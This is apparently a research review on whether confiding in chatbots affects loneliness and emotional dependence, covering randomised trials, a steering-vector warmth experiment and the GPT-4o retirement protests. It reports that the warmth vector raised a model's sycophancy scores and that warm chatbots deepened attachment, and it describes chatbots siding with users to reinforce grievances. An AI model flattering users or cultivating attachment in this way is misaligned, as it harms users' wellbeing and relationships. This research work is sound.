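Randomised trials avoid this problem, and average depression fell among people who used Therabot, Kai, Limbic Care and ChatGPT. But these trials lasted from three weeks to a few months, and most left out some of the people at greatest risk. The Limbic trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kai's excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders. So the trials can't rule out harm to someone who is seriously ill and talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

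## Does confiding in a chatbot make people more or less lonely?

A conversation with a chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. The relief doesn't seem to build up over weeks, and in the largest experiment so far, people who had personal conversations with AI every day became lonelier than people who carried on as usual. In Pew's June 2026 poll, Americans were twice as likely to think chatbots hurt lonely people as to think chatbots help them. The longer experiments partly support the view that chatbots hurt lonely people, but the shortest ones contradict it.

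Loneliness is the feeling of having less social connection than one wants. It is different from being alone, since someone can eat dinner alone every night and not mind, or feel lonely in a marriage. Most of the researchers below measured it with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about how often people lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

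The most favourable evidence comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In April 2023, they paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and asked them how lonely they felt before and after. The table shows average loneliness scores out of 100.

| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
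| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, after a conversation with either a chatbot or a person. But the groups were small, and judging by the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between chatbot and person extends 6 or 7 points in either direction, as large as the effect. The chatbot's 3.7-point lead over YouTube could also be due to chance. The human partners were strangers doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

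The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question. That would normally be alarming, but the question seems to have been confusing, and the results held when they included these people.

People felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had expected. On a scale that combined feeling lonely with feeling disconnected, they predicted a score of 44 and scored 34. A year later, another group's predictions were much closer to what users experienced, perhaps because ChatGPT had made chatbots more familiar.

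How a chatbot talks makes a large difference to its effect on loneliness. In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that offered no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no clear effect. ChatGPT is normally warmer than the formal assistant, so its effect may fall between those of the first two.

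The researchers attribute most of the companion's advantage to "feeling heard", the sense that someone has taken in one's thoughts with attention, empathy and respect. Users of the companion scored 71 out of 100 for this, compared with 25 for users of the assistant. This fits the American survey by Park and colleagues, in which expecting comfort predicted interest in chatbots better than convenience did. But the friendly instructions changed many aspects of the conversation at once, so the experiment can't isolate feeling heard as the cause.

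De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week in April 2024. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only answered the loneliness questions. In the companion group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. If each drop had lasted, loneliness would have fallen by 41 points over the seven days, which is more than the average score before a conversation. Most of the relief must therefore have worn off by the next day.

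Both groups became less lonely over the week. In the control group, loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, possibly because people felt cared for when asked about their feelings each day, so there is no reason to credit the chatbot with the week-long decline. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the benefit as "momentary reductions". Brief relief can still be worth having, such as late at night, but it is different from becoming less lonely over time.

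### Two or three weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) looked for a lasting change in loneliness among 296 first-term students. They chose this group because starting university puts people at risk of loneliness, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. For two weeks, some students texted Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

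Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who talked to Sam did no better than those who kept a journal, although their mood was less negative after chatting than the journal group's was after writing. After the two weeks, the students with human partners were also the most likely to keep going.

Neither the students' effort nor the empathy they received easily explains the difference. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was human or not, according to 404 Media, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can look after someone else, and a chatbot doesn't need looking after.

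A simpler possibility is that some of the benefit came from gaining an acquaintance on campus. Students in the human pairs met in person at the start, according to a summary of the study by Metko, so they may have run into each other at lunch, or hoped to. That would still favour people over chatbots, but it would not show that texting a complete stranger is enough.

The trial also had only about 99 students in each group. A comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so Sam could have slightly raised or lowered loneliness without the trial detecting it.

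*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a similar result. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Neglect of the task can't explain this, because participants kept it up 6.6 days a week. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after two, whereas one would expect a weaker desire if the chatbot had satisfied their need for company. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no benefit to social or emotional health.

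### A month of personal conversations

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that most people want more social connection than they have and that chatbots could help. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested this idea on a far larger scale than anyone before them. Their experiment covered 12,365 French adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. They asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual.

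The people who received the instruction became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and they ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant. Osmonbekov writes that they thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the experiment had no group that talked to humans, so it can't support that comparison.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the analysis plan the researchers wrote before the experiment began, gives reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words and cope with them, or it might keep their attention on their problems. The plan also specified the outcomes and the main calculation, which left the researchers little room to pick out the most striking results.

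The main calculation compares everyone the researchers asked to talk to an AI with everyone they didn't ask, whether or not people did as asked. Researchers call the difference between the two groups the intention-to-treat effect, or the effect of being assigned. Leaving out people who ignored the instruction would spoil the comparison, because those who talk to an AI for 28 days in a row may be unusually conscientious or have unusually empty evenings, and the control group would not have been filtered in the same way.

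Being assigned to talk to an AI every day usually has a smaller effect than doing so, because some people ignore the instruction and others were already talking to one daily. Suppose that being assigned raises loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and that the instruction changes the behaviour of half the group. If the instruction affects loneliness only by getting people to talk to an AI, the whole rise comes from that half, whose loneliness has increased by an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.10 standard deviations.

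In the French experiment, the instruction substantially raised emotional and social use of AI, but the researchers never saw the conversations. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), participants in both groups counted the days on which they talked to an AI about personal matters. Any estimate of the effect of use therefore depends on these self-reports. It also assumes that the instruction affected participants only through the conversations, which could be wrong. For example, someone who ignores a daily instruction to talk about her feelings may still be reminded each evening that she has nobody to talk to.

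An experiment this large can detect effects too small for most people to notice. The researchers planned for 10,000 participants, expected a fifth to drop out, and calculated that they could still reliably detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, that is 0.15 points. A statistically significant rise in loneliness is good evidence that the average rose, but it doesn't mean that a typical participant became noticeably lonelier.

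Dropout could distort the result if the people who enjoyed the conversations were the ones who skipped the final survey. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout didn't depend on which group people were in, and the researchers planned to check this again in the full experiment.

The control group is a bigger weakness. Its members carried on with their lives, while the other participants talked to the AI every day about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns. Writing about the same things in a diary for a month might also have made people lonelier. A diary group, like Li's, would have helped to show how much of the harm came from the AI.

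Participants' expectations may also have affected the results. Those who shared the common belief that AI isolates people might have looked for signs of isolation after a month of chatting and reported more of them. Expectations explain the result about dinners less well, because counting dinners is easier than judging how lonely one feels.

### People who choose to talk more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared nine ways of using ChatGPT among 981 people over four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and were asked to have personal conversations, have non-personal ones or talk about whatever they liked. The study in which Shi and colleagues saw preferences shift towards AI had the same number of people and lasted as long, so the two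 probably used the same participants.

The nine conditions made no significant difference to loneliness or to how much people socialised. But people who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, were lonelier and socialised less.

The trial can't show that long conversations make people lonely, because the researchers randomly assigned the mode and topic but let people decide how long to talk. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may spend more evenings with ChatGPT and also be lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start wouldn't help, since the break-up came later. Lasting traits could also produce the link. Fortune (2025) reports that people with stronger tendencies towards emotional attachment were lonelier, and if they also talk to chatbots for longer, that alone could explain why longer conversations go with loneliness.

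A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), did report differences between the conditions after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely than text users, and people who had personal conversations were lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked.

Adjusting for time spent can undo the benefit of random assignment. If nearly everyone assigned to voice talked for 20 minutes, but only lonely people typed for that long, comparing voice and text users who spent 20 minutes would make the text users look lonelier, even if typing had no effect on them. The finding that the assigned conditions made no significant difference is more reliable.

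The companion paper also found that participants as a whole were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the four weeks than at the start. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether it caused either change. De Freitas's control group became less lonely in a week just by answering questions, and people may socialise less in one month than in the previous one for many reasons.

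OpenAI also ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, according to Fortune. Researchers can find patterns of use in such records that they couldn't find in a trial of a thousand people, including patterns among people who would never sign up for a study. But the records don't establish whether talking to a chatbot makes people more or less lonely, because these users also decided for themselves how much to talk.

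### Which comes first?

People who turn to chatbots for company are lonelier than those who don't. In France, 40% of people who use "relational AI" always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else, according to CRÉDOC. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found poor well-being among those who had few friends and used it for companionship. Lonely people may simply be more likely to look for a companion, so these findings don't show that chatbots cause loneliness, despite the headline.

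Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four Western countries for a year (2,149 of them, according to PsyPost). They examined whether changes in people's use of chatbots for social purposes predicted later changes in loneliness, and vice versa.

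The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research in which the answer depended on how researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict feeling less connected.

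The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely, because only the first effect appeared with both measures. The broader measure may change too slowly to pick up harm within months, but the single question may equally pick up passing moods.

As with depression, knowing which came first doesn't establish the cause. Moving to a new city, for example, might lead someone to turn to a chatbot in the first month and feel isolated by the fourth. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

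### What happens when people stop

Researchers can also look for harm by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked a random half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

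Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.19). They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

Hardly any of this use involved confiding. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations involved relationships or personal reflection. The result suggests that asking ChatGPT for practical help, such as a recipe, can replace a phone call to a parent, but it doesn't show what happens when someone confides in ChatGPT about a problem such as a divorce.

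Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many of the most attached users. People in the two-week group could earn $80 for following the rules, while the others could earn less than $6. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the others, though adjusting for this dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew whether they had given up ChatGPT, so those who expected the break to be good for them may have reported that it was.

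The effect was much smaller than the 0.3 standard deviations the researchers designed the experiment to detect. Small effects that just reach statistical significance often shrink when someone repeats the study, so the estimate of 0.10 may be too high.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results look less contradictory beside what each comparison group was doing.

| Source | Length | Alternative to the chatbot | Loneliness with the chatbot |
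|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Doing nothing | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Talking to a stranger | Similar |
| UBC | 2 weeks | One-sentence journal | Similar |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Texting another student | Fell only with the student |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Word games | Similar |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
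| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Giving up AI | Higher |

Chatbots did best when compared with sitting alone with nothing to do, and worst when compared with ordinary life, which includes other people. De Freitas and colleagues told participants not to do anything else social during the 15 minutes, so talking to the chatbot couldn't replace talking to a friend, as it can at home.

Results also depend on a study's length, because people surveyed after 15 minutes report how they feel just after a pleasant conversation, while people surveyed after a month report on their lives. The French participants enjoyed their conversations but still ended up lonelier, so good ratings of a conversation are a poor guide to its longer-term effects.

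The experiments may disagree partly because they differ in size. If daily conversations raise loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, Fréget and colleagues could detect the effect with 12,000 adults, but Li and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it with 296 students. Their finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a small harm in the larger study.

Whether people want to talk could also matter. Few French adults would otherwise have had a personal conversation with an AI every day, and a contented person assigned to do so might have to look for something to be unhappy about. The experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that people who choose a chatbot may get more comfort from it than people told to use one. But they may also be the most likely to let it replace contact with other people, so it isn't clear which way the French result would change among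 people who chose to use a chatbot.

The effect could also depend on how lonely people are at the start. Most people in a general sample aren't very lonely and have more contact to lose than to gain. Dunn points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. In a pilot programme in New York, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. That is encouraging, but loneliness can fall during a study for other reasons, as it did in De Freitas's control group. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people who were more and less lonely at the start, which would be a better test of Dunn's suggestion.

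### Displacement or rumination

Chatbots might make people lonelier in two main ways. The first is displacement, in which people talk to a chatbot instead of to other people. The second is rumination, which means going over the same problems again and again without resolving them. A chatbot may encourage rumination because it will discuss the same problems as often as the user likes.

If displacement is the cause of loneliness, people should spend less time with others, and it shouldn't matter much whether they use the chatbot for personal problems or for work. If rumination is the cause, the harm should come from personal conversations, and people should feel worse even if they see their friends as often as before.

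Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that chatbot use displaces human contact. Their participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, which give little occasion for rumination, and socialised more when they stopped using it. In 7.7% of their written answers, participants mentioned asking people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers estimated that more time spent socialising explained some of the fall in loneliness, and that greater satisfaction with social contact explained a larger share. These estimates are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign anyone to socialise, and feeling less lonely may itself make people more sociable.

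The trial by Fang and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people lonelier by encouraging rumination, since personal conversations produced no more loneliness than non-personal ones. Li's trial also counts somewhat against this idea, since talking to Sam, a supportive chatbot, improved students' mood. But Sam was instructed to be positive and to help students settle in at university. A general-purpose chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel might have a different effect.

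The French experiment fits both explanations, as people became more depressed and also ate alone more often. The chatbot seems unlikely to have displaced time with friends, because the researchers asked for only one brief conversation a day. But the conversation may replace a reason to meet. Someone who has already talked through a bad day with ChatGPT has less need to ring a friend, who might have suggested going out to eat. People who turn to AI to avoid burdening anyone, the most common reason in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, could easily miss this effect.

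Rumination could also displace human contact. Louis Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. A woman who complains about her sister to a chatbot that agrees with her may feel better for the evening, then put off a call that might have ended the quarrel. The French plan predicted that chatbots would be more likely to damage relationships among people who felt the AI was biased towards their side in a conflict.

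Researchers could separate the explanations by combining designs they have already used. They could assign people to have daily personal conversations with an AI, have daily practical conversations with it, keep a daily diary about personal matters, or do none of these. They would also record every day whom participants saw and what participants kept thinking about. If the diary made people as lonely as the personal conversations did, dwelling on problems would be the likelier cause. If both kinds of conversation reduced contact with other people and the diary didn't, the likelier cause would be displacement.

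## Do people become dependent on chatbots?

Some people grow attached to a chatbot within weeks, and warmer chatbots produce more attachment than colder ones. There is much less evidence that people lose control of their use or that the attachment harms them.

Emotional dependence means needing or craving contact with a chatbot, or being distressed at losing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more strictly, as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Someone upset because ChatGPT is down for the evening might meet only the looser definition. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which doesn't exactly match either definition.

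People can come to rely on a chatbot without deciding to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support often begins during practical tasks. Someone who wants help with a tense email may start complaining about the colleague it is for, get a sympathetic reply, and return the next time work goes badly.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A smoker may crave a cigarette she no longer enjoys much.

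Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this separation distress. It is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another.

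The researchers ran two trials between April and June 2025 with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was, whether people discussed personal matters or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

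### How a steering vector changes a chatbot's warmth

The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The model turns each piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers and passes that list through many layers of calculation before predicting the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's list partway through these layers.

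Suppose the model's list were only three numbers long, (2, 5, 1), and the steering vector were (1, −2, 0). Adding the vector at full strength gives (3, 3, 1), adding it at half strength gives (2.5, 4, 1), and subtracting it gives (1, 7, 1). The remaining layers then work with the altered numbers, so the model writes a different reply.

To find a vector that controlled warmth, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and an impersonal one. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences or showed an interest in the user as a friend might. They trained the vector until adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The trials used settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

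Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can undo them. When the researchers simulated users asking a chatbot to change its style, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered chatbots shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also changed how much the model agreed with people. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of settings. Some of the effects attributed to "warmth" may therefore be due to sycophancy.

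### Four weeks of conversation

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month, while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19 per session. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold chatbot.

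The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| User feels understood | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
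| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |

Every difference except the one in helpfulness is too large to be due to chance. On average, people still considered the chatbot more of a tool than a friend, but warmth moved them considerably towards "friend". This shift happened within the first week and changed little afterwards.

Attachment, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the chatbot less at full strength. Claims of personal experience may seem false or unsettling when a program makes too many of them. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, already fairly close to the one that produced the most attachment.

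Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups didn't differ in emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05). They also didn't clearly differ in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out anything but a very small effect of warmth. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the comparison doesn't show whether doing so is better than not talking to one.

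People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the last. This is partly because the reliance score included acting on the chatbot's advice, and policy debates give people little advice to act on. Those who discussed personal matters also became more interested in AI companionship.

At the end, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). A difference of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. It doesn't show that the personal conversations did harm, because the policy debates may have helped. Compared with people in the single-session trial, those who debated policy ended up in better emotional health, and those who discussed personal matters were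 about the same.

For that last comparison, Kirk and colleagues recruited people for both trials from the same pool but didn't randomly assign them to one trial or the other. The French experiment described earlier randomly assigned some people to carry on as usual, so its finding that daily personal conversations increased loneliness and depression is better evidence of harm.

### Saying goodbye

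At the end of the trials, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left.

Some people would say goodbye to any chatbot out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. The increase suggests that attachment grew with use, but this comparison wasn't randomised either.

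The chatbot's warmth had no clear overall effect on whether people said goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other warmth settings.

### What does a "number needed to harm" of 23 mean?

People can respond very differently from the average, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, and sorted people into four groups.

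| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They interpreted falling liking with rising wanting as a sign that dependence was forming. To show how much warmth added to the risk, they used the number needed to harm, a medical statistic for how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. It is calculated as

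1 ÷ (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, or about 4 more in every 100. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25 in 100 users of warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 21 in 100 users of cold ones. Most of the people who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

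The number fell to 11, or about 9 more people in 100, when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. This comparison is closer to how people use companion chatbots, though hardly anyone who confides in a warm chatbot would otherwise debate policy with a cold one.

The figure of 23 is imprecise. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk (a one-sided test) and got a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from almost no extra people to about 9 extra in every 100.

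"Harm" is also a strong word for this pattern. The researchers sorted people by the direction of change, so someone whose separation distress rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 could count as wanting the chatbot more. The weekly question may also have meant something different in the final week. In the first three weeks, people would use the chatbot again on Monday, but in the fourth they were about to lose it, and most of the average rise in separation distress came in that week. The impending loss can't by itself explain why warm chatbots produced more distress than cold ones, but it could inflate the share of people in every group who seemed to want the chatbot more.

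The trial also could not show anyone losing control, because participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for a few minutes at set times and had no opportunity to keep talking late into the night. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a summary of a talk by Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, describes the results as "addiction-like patterns". The trial supports a more modest conclusion, that warmth makes people somewhat more attached to a chatbot without making it more useful or improving their health.

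### Attachment without dependence

A smaller study, mostly by Microsoft researchers, measured attachment and dependence separately. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in summer 2024. They asked 89 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal or social matters with ChatGPT, Gemini, Pi or Microsoft's Copilot. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual.

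The table shows how much scores changed, as a percentage of where they started.

| Measure | Daily personal use | Usual use | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to AI | +60.8% | +27.8% | 33.0 (2.3 to 63.7) |
| Perceived empathy of AI | +34.7% | +8.9% | 25.8 (10.8 to 40.8) |
| Dependence on AI | +9.0% | +9.7% | −0.7 (−11.7 to 10.3) |
| Withdrawal symptoms | +18.4% | +16.1% | 2.2 (−16.4 to 20.9) |

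The large percentage rise in attachment may reflect a small change in answers, since moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a 100% increase. The average answer was 2.58, on the "disagree" side of neutral. Still, 36 of the 89 daily users agreed at the end of the study that they felt attached. One said of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night".

Dependence, by contrast, rose no more among daily users than among the others. The questionnaire covered over-reliance, excessive use, withdrawal, loss of control and damage to other parts of life. At the end of the study, 13 of the 89 daily users and 9 of the 60 others had at least one of these symptoms, about 15% of each group.

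Chandra and colleagues report that withdrawal symptoms increased by nearly the same amount among daily users and in the other group. Only the increase among daily users was statistically significant, but because the two were so close, this is poor evidence that the conversations caused it. Among daily users, withdrawal symptoms increased more in those who had often used AI before the study. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more also reported more emotional dependence.

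The study was too small to rule out a modest rise in dependence, and about a quarter of participants dropped out. By the end, 33% of daily users called AI a primary source of mental health and emotional support, compared with 8% of other participants. That could be an early sign of reliance, but the researchers had asked the daily users to turn to AI for this support every day.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

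On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had been talking to for over a year, with GPT-5. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

The protests show attachment that no researcher had encouraged. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protests. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today". Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, said that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". About 27% of the posts expressed this kind of attachment, and 13% described practical reliance, such as a creative business built around the model, with some posts expressing both.

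Users also objected to having no choice. They described the change as "forced" or "imposed" in only 31 posts, but in about half of these they demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Grief was no more common in the 31 posts, so some of the anger may have been the kind that follows any unwelcome update.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found a similar mixture of reasons over a longer period, in 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Most posts gave no reason, so those about trust, support or relationships made up only about 15% of all posts clear enough to classify.

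*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) classified 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people think about relationships, but the sample is too small and informal to test that. English speakers who were upset may simply have been more inclined to joke about it.

None of these studies can show how common such attachment was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who didn't care about GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure leaves out anyone who missed GPT-4o but wasn't paying for access to it. Even so, 0.1% would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

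The posts also don't show what happened to people afterwards. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined, which could mean that users recovered, found another chatbot or gave up protesting. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year, grieved when an update made it colder, and then stopped using it altogether. Someone who can stop may have been deeply attached without being dependent in the stricter sense.

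### Telling reliance from dependence

Attachment is not in itself harmful. People miss friends who move away, and clients may be sad when a successful course of therapy ends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four established signs of attachment, including a lasting desire to be close. But psychologists find the same signs in healthy bonds between people, so finding them in chatbot users doesn't show that the bond is unhealthy.

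Kirk and colleagues accept that attachment can deepen in a healthy way as novelty fades, as in a long marriage. They were concerned because people felt less understood by the chatbot over the month while their separation distress rose, and because warmth did not improve their health. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, though a month may be too short for either benefits or serious harm to appear.

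Some researchers think talk of addiction is premature. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) note that at least four questionnaires measure "ChatGPT addiction" using criteria borrowed from drug use. They argue that a behaviour should be called addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and difficulty functioning in daily life, and that studies of chatbots have not found such evidence.

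The wording of questionnaires can make ordinary use look like a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) quotes the statement "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", which an accountant who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might agree with. Sharing feelings with a chatbot doesn't necessarily indicate dependence either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, counted comfort with sharing vulnerable feelings as attachment only if the user also showed emotional dependence or described a relationship. By that standard, the small rise in self-disclosure with warm chatbots in the British trial is little evidence of dependence.

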